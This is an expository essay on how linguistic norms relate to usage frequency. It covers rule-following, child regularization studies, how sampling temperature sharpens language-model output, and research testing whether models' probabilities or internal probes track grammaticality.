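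For living rules, "current practice" is ambiguous because it includes both the majority who say "Who did you give it to?" and the editors and lawyers who correct it. Barber and Stainton's comparison with manners may help. Dress codes are arbitrary, but once people have adopted one, a bikini is out of place at a thesis defence. By the same reasoning, "Told by who?" could be a mistake in a barrister's chambers and acceptable in a pub.

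### Dispositions to make mistakes

Pullum relies on what speakers do when nothing distracts them, so he needs a way to tell their mistakes from the rest of their behaviour. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that no record of behaviour could provide this, even one that included what a person would do in every possible situation.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, so they don't show that you ought to say 125 now.

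Kripke objects that being disposed to say 125 all along doesn't settle what you meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry might answer 115, and we would say that this person means addition but got the sum wrong. If people's dispositions fixed what they mean, 115 would be the right answer for the operation this person means, and nobody could ever make a systematic mistake.

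Kripke objected to saving the idea by considering only what people would say under good conditions, when they are rested and paying attention, because we would then have to say which conditions are good. If they are the ones in which people give the answers that fit what they mean, we have assumed what we were trying to explain.

This is a problem for Pullum's appeal to undistracted speakers, though we can often describe a distraction without first deciding which answer is correct. Bock and Miller's students made agreement errors in a hurry, while Qian and Levy's readers, who had time to edit, fixed most of the errors they saw. It seems reasonable to trust the slower responses. With "who" and "whom", however, slower responses may be worse evidence of how someone's own English works, because people with time to think also have time to remember what a teacher told them.

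Kripke's examples come from arithmetic, and Pullum extends the worry to grammar with a sentence that describes Watergate as "a disaster from which" Nixon's second term would "never … recover from". A complete account of the speaker's brain would explain how the second "from" got there, but not what makes it incorrect.

Kripke's own solution was to look beyond the individual. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. This works for one person's odd habit, but less well for errors like "the key to the cabinets are", which nearly everyone is prone to make, because the community's dispositions include the mistake too.

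### A game lost by mistake or on purpose

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result about whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. People often fail to get what they want, so the machine would have to work out their goals and their flaws at the same time.

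Imagine that Ana plays noughts and crosses with her young nephew. In ten games she gets two in a row with the third square free. She completes the row in seven of them. In the other three she plays elsewhere, and her nephew wins. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win every game | She overlooks the winning square 30 percent of the time |
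| To let her nephew win about three games in ten | She does exactly what she intends |
| To lose every game | She blunders into winning 70 percent of the time |
| Nothing in particular | She completes the row 70 percent of the time out of habit |

Watching more games won't help, because all four explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this. The policy, π, is the person's complete pattern of behaviour. A reward function, *R*, describes what the person values, and a planner, *p*, describes how the person turns values into actions, flaws included. A planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. For any *R*, some planner fits, since a planner could ignore the reward and output π.

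Scientists usually deal with this kind of excess by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, written *K*. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy, by applying *p* to *R*. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

*K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − a small constant

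But some absurd pairs come very close to this limit. In one, the person values nothing and just acts out π. In another, the person values doing exactly what π specifies and never fails. In a third, the person hates doing what π specifies and always picks the worst option. Each needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. Most of us would favour the explanation that Ana wants to win but doesn't always pay attention. That explanation has to separate her goal from her lapses, which takes additional information. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than the absurd ones, though they argue for this but don't prove it.

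The result carries over to language if we replace goals with norms. Bock and Miller's data fit the norm "match the verb to the subject" together with a tendency to slip when a plural noun comes between them. The data also fit a norm that requires the wrong verb exactly as often as the students used it, with no slips. Ruling out a simple rival, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, doesn't help, because one can always write a more complicated norm that reproduces the figures. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a base model's training penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the figures, whichever explanation is true.

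People tell mistakes from intentions every day, but they do it by assuming what mistakes look like. If Ana groans when her nephew wins, we take the groan as regret and conclude that she wanted to win. But the groan is also behaviour we have to interpret, and a kind aunt who was losing on purpose might groan too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and hold that observation alone can't provide them.

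### The marks of a norm

If we assume that people's corrections and complaints are mostly sincere, we can learn much more from the record. Self-correction is the simplest case. People fairly often say "the key to the cabinets are, I mean is", but few would change "is" to "are". This difference would identify "is" as the norm even if "are" were more frequent. But a self-correction shows only which standard a speaker accepts or fears. Someone who starts to say "between you and me" and switches to "between you and I" is also correcting towards a norm, and LawProse would call the result wrong.

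In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits by whether people criticise those who deviate. A group may have the habit of going to the cinema every Saturday, but nobody reproaches a member who stays at home. If the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, people criticise a man who keeps his on. They regard the breach as a good reason for the criticism, and the man himself will often agree. Hart called this outlook a "critical reflective attitude". An observer who ignored it could learn that cars usually stop at a red light and predict traffic quite well, without grasping that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

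Hart's test explains how a rule such as the speed limit can survive frequent violation. Only some people accept correction on "whom", so by this test the rule has force in some groups and not in others. The test also counts the split-infinitive ban as a real norm among people who accept criticism for breaking it, even though they learned it from a bad argument. The test identifies which norms a group has. Barber and Stainton want us to argue case by case about questions such as whether the group ought to have them.

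People also follow rules they don't accept. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri allowed for this in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). By her definition, a social norm exists in a group when enough people know of a rule and would prefer to follow it under two conditions. They must expect that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it too, perhaps to the point of penalizing those who don't. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm, because people would do it whatever others did or thought.

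Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while most people break it. A job applicant who always says "who" may write "whom" in a covering letter because she expects the employer to approve, even if she sees no merit in the rule. Her expectation may also be mistaken. Ten editors might each remove split infinitives only because they think the other nine object to them. Curme's minor writers, who avoided the construction out of fear, may have been in a similar position.

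Bicchieri measures expectations by asking people separately what they do, what they think others do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of. She often pays them for guessing other people's answers correctly, which discourages them from saying what sounds good. The two kinds of expectation can conflict. When they did in an experiment on sharing money that she published with Erte Xiao in 2009, what people heard about others' conduct influenced them more than what they heard about others' opinions.

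What people say about norms needs checking against ordinary usage. Sampson knew a computing engineer who believed that English requires "an good egg", because he thought the choice between "a" and "an" depended on the first letter of the noun. He can't have learned this from hearing people say it. Anyone who asked him for the rule would have got a sincere but false answer.

Sampson wants linguistics to rest on evidence that more than one person can observe, so he rejects private feelings about sentences as evidence. But he accepts that people's reports of those feelings are observable, and so are an editor's deletion and a speaker's "I mean is".

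## Can a learner follow a rule more consistently than its teachers?

An editor's deletion or a speaker's self-correction ("I mean is") helps a learner see which form to prefer. But learners sometimes use a form more consistently than their teachers did even when their only evidence is how often each form appears. Linguists call this regularization. Children do it readily and adults do it less often, and a common setting for generating text has a similar effect on language models.

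### Simon

The best-known case is a deaf American boy whom researchers call Simon. His parents, who were also deaf, had both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after age 15, and they were his only source of it. People who learn a language that late usually go on making mistakes, and Simon's parents used many forms inconsistently. In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) tested Simon at age 7 and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

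The test covered the meaningful parts, or morphemes, that signers combine into a verb. These are movements, locations, and handshapes, which stand for the kind of object involved. Simon's parents got the movements and locations right about 65 to 75 percent of the time. Simon scored about 20 percent higher, matching the children of native signers.

Simon did less well with handshapes because his parents' usual handshape for vehicles was wrong in ASL. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, report that his father used it 67 percent of the time and his mother 47 percent. Simon used it 73 percent of the time. Singleton and Newport took this as a sign that he wasn't learning ASL from someone else, since another signer would have shown him the correct handshape. He was making his parents' signing more regular, and the result was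 correct only where their most common form was correct.

Children of immigrants in Stockholm did something similar with Swedish. Their parents had learned it late and spoke it in varying ways. The children spoke a more consistent version of their parents' Swedish, but it still differed from the everyday speech of ethnic Swedes.

### Made-up languages

Simon is one child, and nobody could control what he saw. To test regularization directly, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 students a language of 51 invented words. The students watched videotaped scenes, such as a toy boat hitting a girl, and heard a sentence describing each one. The grammar was strict except for the determiner, a small word like "the", which followed nouns 45, 60, 75 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the group. In the groups below 100 percent, nothing in the sentence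 or the scene predicted when it would appear.

After six sessions of just under half an hour each, the students described new scenes. On average, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them. Of the 37 students who knew enough words to take the test, 31 used determiners sometimes but not always, so the average was not just a mix of students who always used them and students who never did.

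Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching and have seen it in much simpler tasks. Suppose one light flashes 70 percent of the time and another flashes 30 percent of the time, in random order. Adults asked to predict the next flash usually pick the first light about 70 percent of the time. They are then right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but would be right 70 percent of the time if they always picked the first light.

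Children behaved differently. Hudson Kam and Newport taught a smaller language, Sillyspeak, to 15 children with an average age of about six. Seven of them heard the determiner 60 percent of the time, and five of those seven then followed a consistent pattern. Only one always used the determiner, and the other four never did. The experimenters meant the determiner to be the majority form, but they had first taught the nouns without it. Counting those lessons, only about 35 percent of the nouns the children heard had a determiner, so the four who never used one may also have been boosting the majority form.

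In a second set of experiments, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, found a way to make adults regularize. Sixty students heard the main determiner for each noun 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of the time, one group heard no determiner, and the others heard 2, 4, 8 or 16 rival determiners scattered at random. The group with no rivals again matched its input. The more rivals there were, the more often students used the main determiner, and with 16 they used it almost 90 percent of the time.

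Each of the 16 rare determiners made up only 2.5 percent of the input, so the students might have failed to learn them. To check this, the experimenters taught 11 more adults a language with nearly the same frequencies, but in which each rare determiner always appeared with the same noun. These students learned the rare determiners well and didn't use the common ones with the wrong nouns. Adults can evidently learn a rare exception if it is predictable, as English speakers do with "feet" and "mice".

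The last experiment compared 30 children with 16 adults. Some heard consistent determiners, and the rest heard a main determiner 60 percent of the time, along with zero, two or four other determiners. Of those who heard inconsistent input, 19 of 22 children settled on a pattern of their own, compared with 2 of 12 adults. The results for some of these children match the 2005 figures exactly, so the two studies apparently share participants. Again, the children's pattern wasn't always to use the most common form. Only eight of the 22 always used the main determiner, and another eight never used any determiner. One child used it after objects but never after subjects, a rule that nothing in the input supported.

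One explanation for the difference between children and adults is that children can keep track of less, so they drop the variation. This would also explain why adults regularize when they face 16 competing forms. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) offers some support, as it found that artificial neural networks with less capacity developed more regular languages.

### A simple model of Simon

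Simon could have outdone his parents without knowing anything about grammar in advance. Mandelshtam and Komarova showed this with a learning procedure that only adjusts a tally.

Suppose a sign has two forms, A and B. The learner divides *L* points between them and uses each form in proportion to its points. Whenever a parent uses A, one point moves from B to A, unless A already has them all. Whenever a parent uses B, one point moves the other way. If the parents use A 70 percent of the time, points move towards A more often than away from it, and the learner usually ends up with nearly all of them on A. When a parent then uses B, A loses only one point, which the next use of A usually restores.

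Let *ν* be the share of the time that the parents use A, and let λ = *ν*/(1 − *ν*). In the long run, the learner's average use of A is

1 + (1/*L*) × [(*L* + 1)/(λ^(*L*+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

If the parents use A 70 percent of the time, a learner with 10 points uses it about 93 percent of the time. With 20 points this rises to about 96 percent, but the learner takes longer to get there because each example changes the balance less. If the parents use A only 40 percent of the time, a learner with 10 points uses it about 19 percent of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova proved that with two forms the procedure always boosts the more common one.

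Their simulations show that when there are three or more forms, the most common one can gain even without a majority. This could explain how Simon learned the sign for "plane". One of his parents used the correct sign 44 percent of the time and the other 11 percent, yet Simon used it 67 percent of the time. The correct sign may still have been the most common one he saw, if his parents' mistakes were spread over several signs.

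The model shows that a result like Simon's doesn't require inborn grammatical knowledge, although he may have had some. It fits his average scores only roughly, as Mandelshtam and Komarova acknowledge. It also can't explain the child who used determiners only after objects, because its tally doesn't record where in the sentence a form appears.

### Turning down the temperature

A base model's training pushes it towards probability matching, as the earlier arithmetic with "is" and "are" showed. But the program that generates text can usually adjust the learned probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it samples each token from the model's own probabilities. At a lower temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At temperatures near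 zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a model has learned that writers follow a rule 70 percent of the time and break it in one particular way the other 30 percent. At a temperature of 0.2, the power is 5, and the model follows the rule in this share of cases:

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.168 / 0.1705 = 98.6%

If writers follow the rule only 40 percent of the time, the same setting works against it:

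0.4⁵ / (0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 0.0102 / 0.088 = 11.6%

The second result depends on everyone breaking the rule in the same way. Suppose instead that the 60 percent of violations consist of six different mistakes, each with a probability of 10 percent. The correct form is then the most likely single choice, and it rises to 99.4 percent. The table gives the share of cases in which the model follows the rule at three temperatures:

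| What the model has learned | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule followed 85%, one rival form | 85% | 97.0% | 99.98% |
| Rule followed 70%, one rival form | 70% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| Rule followed 40%, one rival form | 40% | 30.8% | 11.6% |
| Rule followed 40%, six rival forms | 40% | 72.7% | 99.4% |

The last two rows resemble Simon's handshapes for vehicles and planes. His parents got both wrong more often than not, but one wrong form clearly dominated only for vehicles.

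### A vote among the writers

If a model has learned its training text well, the probability it gives each possible next token reflects how many writers would have used that token there. Picking the most probable token therefore amounts to picking the winner of a vote among those writers.

A majority vote can be right more often than any of the voters. Suppose three people each have a 70 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right 78 percent of the time, and with 11 people, 92 percent of the time. But if each person has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right 35 percent of the time with three people and 25 percent with 11.

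Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on records of online games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models saw only the written moves and the result, without a board or a statement of the rules. The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several difficulty levels.

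At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed its sources. This fits Zhang and colleagues' proof that, if every source is equally likely to supply the answer in any given situation, a model that reproduces the mixture exactly can't do better than the best source, because it only averages them.

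Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away a queen. Other weak players blunder in different positions, so in any one position better moves are usually more common than the blunder.

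The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players were too similar. In common positions their moves varied less than those of the weaker groups, so a vote would remove fewer individual errors. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the players make.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly in a later study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places and generated text about it from simulated authors. In one experiment, each author was right about only 20 percent of the facts and gave random wrong answers for the rest. A model trained on 100 such authors answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the simulated authors.

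A 20 percent success rate is enough here because about 20 of the 100 authors give the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, in which case a vote doesn't help. But a model can still do better than any of its sources if they write more about what they know than about what they don't. When the simulated authors did this and there were enough of them, the model's score was close to perfect, even though each author knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts.

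A chess move or a factual answer can be right or wrong regardless of how many people would choose it. A move can lose the game even if every player in the collection would have made it. There is no such independent check for "between you and I", because people disagree about whether the phrase's popularity should count toward its being correct.

### Models as students of a made-up language

The arithmetic assumes that a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its input. This may not hold when the model has to apply a pattern to words it has never seen. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on a made-up language that other researchers had taught to people. The models learned from examples in the prompt, with no further training. (OpenAI has since released much stronger models.)

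The language had nine nouns. In one version, five formed their plural with "-ka" and each of the other four had its own ending. In the other version, only three took "-ka" and six were exceptions. Because the "-ka" nouns came up more often, "-ka" still made up 59 percent of the plurals in this second version, compared with 75.5 percent in the first. The learners then had to form plurals of six new nouns. They used "-ka" this often:

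| Learner | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "-ka" in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Human adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

On average, o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as it appeared in the input, as if it were matching probabilities. But its runs, like the adults, varied greatly, with some using "-ka" for every new noun and others for hardly any. The children seem to have gone by how many nouns took "-ka" rather than how many plurals they heard with it. They extended "-ka" when most nouns took it and largely gave it up when most didn't.

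GPT-4o is the more surprising case because Ma and Xu ran it at a temperature of 0. If its probabilities had matched the input, it should have used "-ka" nearly every time in both versions, since no other ending was nearly as common. Instead it used "-ka" less often than the adults did, and almost never when most nouns were exceptions. Ma and Xu suggest that it was sensitive to how many of the nouns were regular. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities the model has inferred, which can be quite different from the frequencies in the examples.

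In this language each exception belonged to a particular noun, so the models had no random errors to correct. We therefore learn more about how they extended a pattern than about whether they would have regularized the inconsistent determiners in Hudson Kam and Newport's languages. Ma and Xu also gave the models written versions of the tasks, without the pictures that the original participants saw.

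The models' performance depended heavily on the task. In another made-up language, the learners had to judge sentences after seeing 24 correct examples. People improved over the test, but neither model did. GPT-4o accepted only about 60 percent of the correct sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything, often explaining that a sentence had to match one of the examples. In a third experiment, where the learners found out after each answer whether it was right, both models improved with practice much as people had.

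### Slips and shared errors

Sharpening partly explains how a model can write with fewer violations than its training text. Take the hurried speakers who say "The key to the cabinets are" 15 percent of the time. If a model has learned this rate exactly, *e* is 15 percent, and at a temperature of 0.2 the error rate in its own writing, *m*, falls to about 0.02 percent, or one case in nearly 6,000. This happens as long as "is" is the more common choice in that place, even if the model hasn't learned that verbs agree with their subjects. So a model's clean prose is weak evidence that it has learned a rule, unless we know how the program chose the words. Better evidence comes from sentences where the more common choice is ungrammatical.

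Sharpening has less predictable effects on living rules, because the majority changes from one collection of text to another. In the online news that Language Log searched, phrases like "between him and I" were slightly more common than the versions with "me". If we treat this as a choice between "I" and "me", a model that had learned those proportions would choose "I" 53 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 66 percent of the time at 0.2. A model that had learned from the collection Kikuchi used, where "me" was much more common, would choose "I" 17 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about once in 3,000 cases at 0.2. Lowering the temperature would therefore help an editor who wanted to remove "between him and I" from the second model's output, but would make the phrase more frequent in the first's.

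The majority form can also change with the construction. In Kikuchi's counts, full questions that open with a preposition nearly always have "whom", probably because people who would say "who" put the preposition at the end instead, leaving the formal construction to those who follow the rule. Similarly, the writers in Abreu and colleagues' paper wrote mostly about what they knew. A model with sharpened probabilities would keep "whom" after "to" at the start of a question, but in questions like "Who did you give it to?" it would drop "whom" almost completely unless something else in the text marked "whom" as the approved form.

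## Do language models distinguish the grammatical from the frequent?

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a grammatical mistake, but people are more likely to say it than a long, correct sentence about a key being too rusty to fit its keyhole. English speakers can tell which sentence is wrong without knowing how often people say either. A base model outputs only probabilities, so it isn't obvious how it could tell a mistake from a correct sentence that people rarely say.

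Wang, Qiu and colleagues adapted the pair from an essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox. Their paper, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the sentence about the rusted key 146 trillion times as much probability as the ungrammatical one. The ratio is almost certainly backwards, because the rusted-key sentence has nine more words and each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. If those words had a typical probability of about 1 in 37, the short, ungrammatical sentence would be roughly 146 trillion times as probable. That direction also fits the paper's argument that a common mistake can be more probable than an unusual correct sentence.

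### The missing cut-off

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, and that they are therefore poor theories of how people know a language. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1957, when he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence, yet people find it grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order. In a slide on a similar pair, Futrell (2026) gives GPT-2's probabilities as about 2⁻⁹⁰ for "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" and 2⁻⁹³ for the reversed version, so the grammatical order is only about eight times as probable. Replacing a common word with a rare one, such as "he" with "Cordelia", would probably change the probability of an ordinary sentence by more than that.

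Evelina Leivada and her colleagues argue that if a sentence's probability (its string probability) shows whether it is grammatical, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing models on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Leivada's group objects that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another.

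*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) tests what affects the probability a model gives a sentence. The researchers wrote 50 sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water" and gave each one four alternative endings, in this case "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". Only "water cold" breaks a rule of grammar. Tears are odd to crave but possible to drink, and laptops are impossible to drink. The researchers then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, in eight models. If probability tracked grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have raised surprisal the most.

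All three kinds of odd ending were much more surprising than "cold beer". But in seven of the eight models, the scrambled endings were about as surprising as the ones like "cold tears", and in the eighth they were less surprising. Endings like "cold laptops" were the most surprising in every model. Leivada and colleagues compare this to trying to tell from a diner's grimace whether food has too much salt. Too much oregano also makes people grimace, so we can't infer salt unless it produces a distinct grimace.

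### Messages and mistakes

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that probability and grammaticality are different, and argue that nobody should have expected a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. One of their reasons applies to any probability model, however good. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so fewer than a million sentences can each have a probability above one in a million. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and nearly all of them will fall below any cut-off. If a model gives an ungrammatical string any probability at all, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that string.

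Their main argument is about how sentences come to be written. Someone has a message to express and either expresses it correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string *s* is then

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *M*, *G*) × P(*G* | *M*) × P(*M*)

where the sum runs over every message *M* and over both values of *G*, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer slips. Reading from the right, P(*M*) is the probability that someone wants to express that message. P(*G* | *M*) is the probability of expressing it correctly, or of failing to. P(*s* | *M*, *G*) is the probability that this particular string is the result. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They also assume that errors are rare and usually leave the sentence close to what the writer intended.

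Suppose that writers slip with probability ε, and that each slip is equally likely to be any of *n* different errors. For a correct sentence and a version of it with one error, the formula gives approximately

P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(*M*)

P(faulty) ≈ (ε/*n*) × P(*M*)

The probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair both depend on how probable their shared message, *M*, is. If we divide one by the other, P(*M*) cancels, and the ratio depends only on the errors. Hu and colleagues defend minimal pairs for this reason, since differences in the probability of the message would otherwise outweigh the effect of grammar.

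Their example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which gives eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People on Earth have much more reason to write about one moon than about several, so an ungrammatical sentence about one moon can be more probable than a grammatical sentence about several.

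Suppose, for illustration, that the message about one moon is 1,000 times as probable as the message about several, and that writers slip 5 percent of the time, split evenly among ten possible errors. If the rarer message has a weight of 1, "The moon emerges" gets 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, "The moon emerge" gets 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and "The moons emerge" gets 0.95. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is therefore about five times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge", but only 1/190 as probable as "The moon emerges".

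With the same numbers, the ungrammatical "The moons emerges" gets a weight of about 5 and beats its correct partner, "The moons emerge". This is because it could equally be "The moon emerges" with a stray *s* on the noun, and that message is very common. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the faulty sentence in each minimal pair is most likely a botched version of the correct one, and that no similar message is much more common. That is reasonable for a test of grammar, but it leaves out a difficult case for anyone learning a norm from usage, where a rare correct form closely resembles a common mistake.

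Real models also respond to things the formula leaves out. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found conditions in which every model tested did worse than chance at rating unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, the models assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". People are no more likely to want to say that a brake issued a ticket than that an explorer did, so the models were presumably responding to the association between brakes and cars.

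### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their formula:

1. Within minimal pairs, the probabilities of the good and the bad sentence should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. This link should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning.
2. The gap in probability within a pair should be larger when people find the bad sentence much worse than the good one. This link should weaken with differences in meaning too.
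3. If we put all the sentences in one pile and ignore the pairs, probability may separate the good from the bad poorly.

They tested these on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and a version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 500 times its size, and for Chinese they used two smaller models.

The first prediction held in both languages, but this is weak evidence about grammar, because even a model that knew only how common each word is would give similar probabilities to two sentences that share nearly all their words. The second prediction is more demanding because it compares the models with human ratings. Larger gaps in probability went with larger gaps in the ratings in both languages, but only the English pairs showed a weaker link when the two sentences differed more in meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too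 little in meaning to show the effect, or that their measure of similarity worked less well for Chinese.

For the third prediction, they calculated how often a randomly chosen good sentence would outscore a randomly chosen bad one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They tried scoring sentences by raw probability, average probability per word and several corrections for common words, but none produced an AUC above 0.75. When the same models compared the two sentences in each pair, they picked the good one about 80 percent of the time.

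Leivada's group had also found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap in probability. According to the formula, even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would show this overlap, so it is not evidence for either side. The formula also fits the "cold laptops" results, because a grammatical sentence about drinking laptops expresses a message that almost nobody has, whereas a scrambled sentence about cold water still expresses a common one.

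Leivada and colleagues are unconvinced by minimal pairs, which they compare to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. If we already know that one of two people has the disorder, the less satisfied one is probably the patient, but a low score alone would not justify a diagnosis. This is a good argument against using probability to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, but it is less persuasive about what models have learned. If a questionnaire picked out the patient in 80 percent of carefully matched pairs, the answers would have to contain some information about the disorder.

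Hu and colleagues leave open why models almost always write grammatical sentences when their probabilities separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones so poorly. Part of the answer may be that writing resembles the paired test. After "The key to the cabinets", a model has to choose between "is" and "are" with the message largely fixed, and it never has to rank that sentence against one on another subject. Lowering the temperature then widens any gap between the probabilities of the two words.

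But the formula describes how people produce text. A model could learn the resulting probabilities without internally separating messages from errors, and we can't tell from string probabilities whether it separates them.

### A detector for damaged sentences

As a language model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Wang and colleagues used a linear probe to look for a sign of grammaticality in these lists. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes its weights but not the language model.

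Wang and colleagues started with 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books. A program damaged them by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" They trained the probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions. Some damaged sentences may have stayed grammatical by chance, but when they used Claude Opus 4.6 to check a sample of 5,000, it classified only about 6 percent as acceptable.

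Real mistakes seldom look like this, so Wang and colleagues tested the probe on errors it had never seen, using three English collections. BLiMP consists of minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has single sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. SyntaxGym includes sentences similar to the example of the key and the cabinets, such as "The farmer near the clerks know many people." The table compares the probe with string probability, averaged per token, in six base models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest 95 percent confidence limit across the models.

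| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs judged correctly | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, separation score | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, separation score | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, separation score | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe did better on all three, although its SyntaxGym scores were still low. Its advantage varied by type of error. On BLiMP's pairs for subject-verb agreement, its accuracy was 88 to 97 percent, against 79 to 88 percent for string probability. But on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, string probability was more accurate in all six models. Perhaps a probe that has learned to detect deleted words mistakes legitimate omissions for errors.

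To test whether the probe detects anything strange, as surprisal does, Wang and colleagues used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with the models' probabilities (between 0.09 and 0.47), and adding the probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve it. So the probe seems to pick up something closer to grammaticality than to general oddness, and the models' internal numbers contain that information even though their sentence probabilities obscure it.

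The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. These are the separation scores for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with the probe trained only on English:

| Language | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Gemma was the most favourable case for the probe. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the probe and string probability tied in Japanese and were almost level in Dutch and Italian. On matched pairs in Dutch, string probability beat the probe in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested across languages.

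Probes trained on one of the other six languages transferred poorly, with scores between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the models learned mostly from English and represent other languages partly in terms of English. However, they tested these probes only in the smallest model and trained them on existing collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences rather than on 50,000 damaged ones. The difference in training material may therefore also partly explain the weaker transfer.

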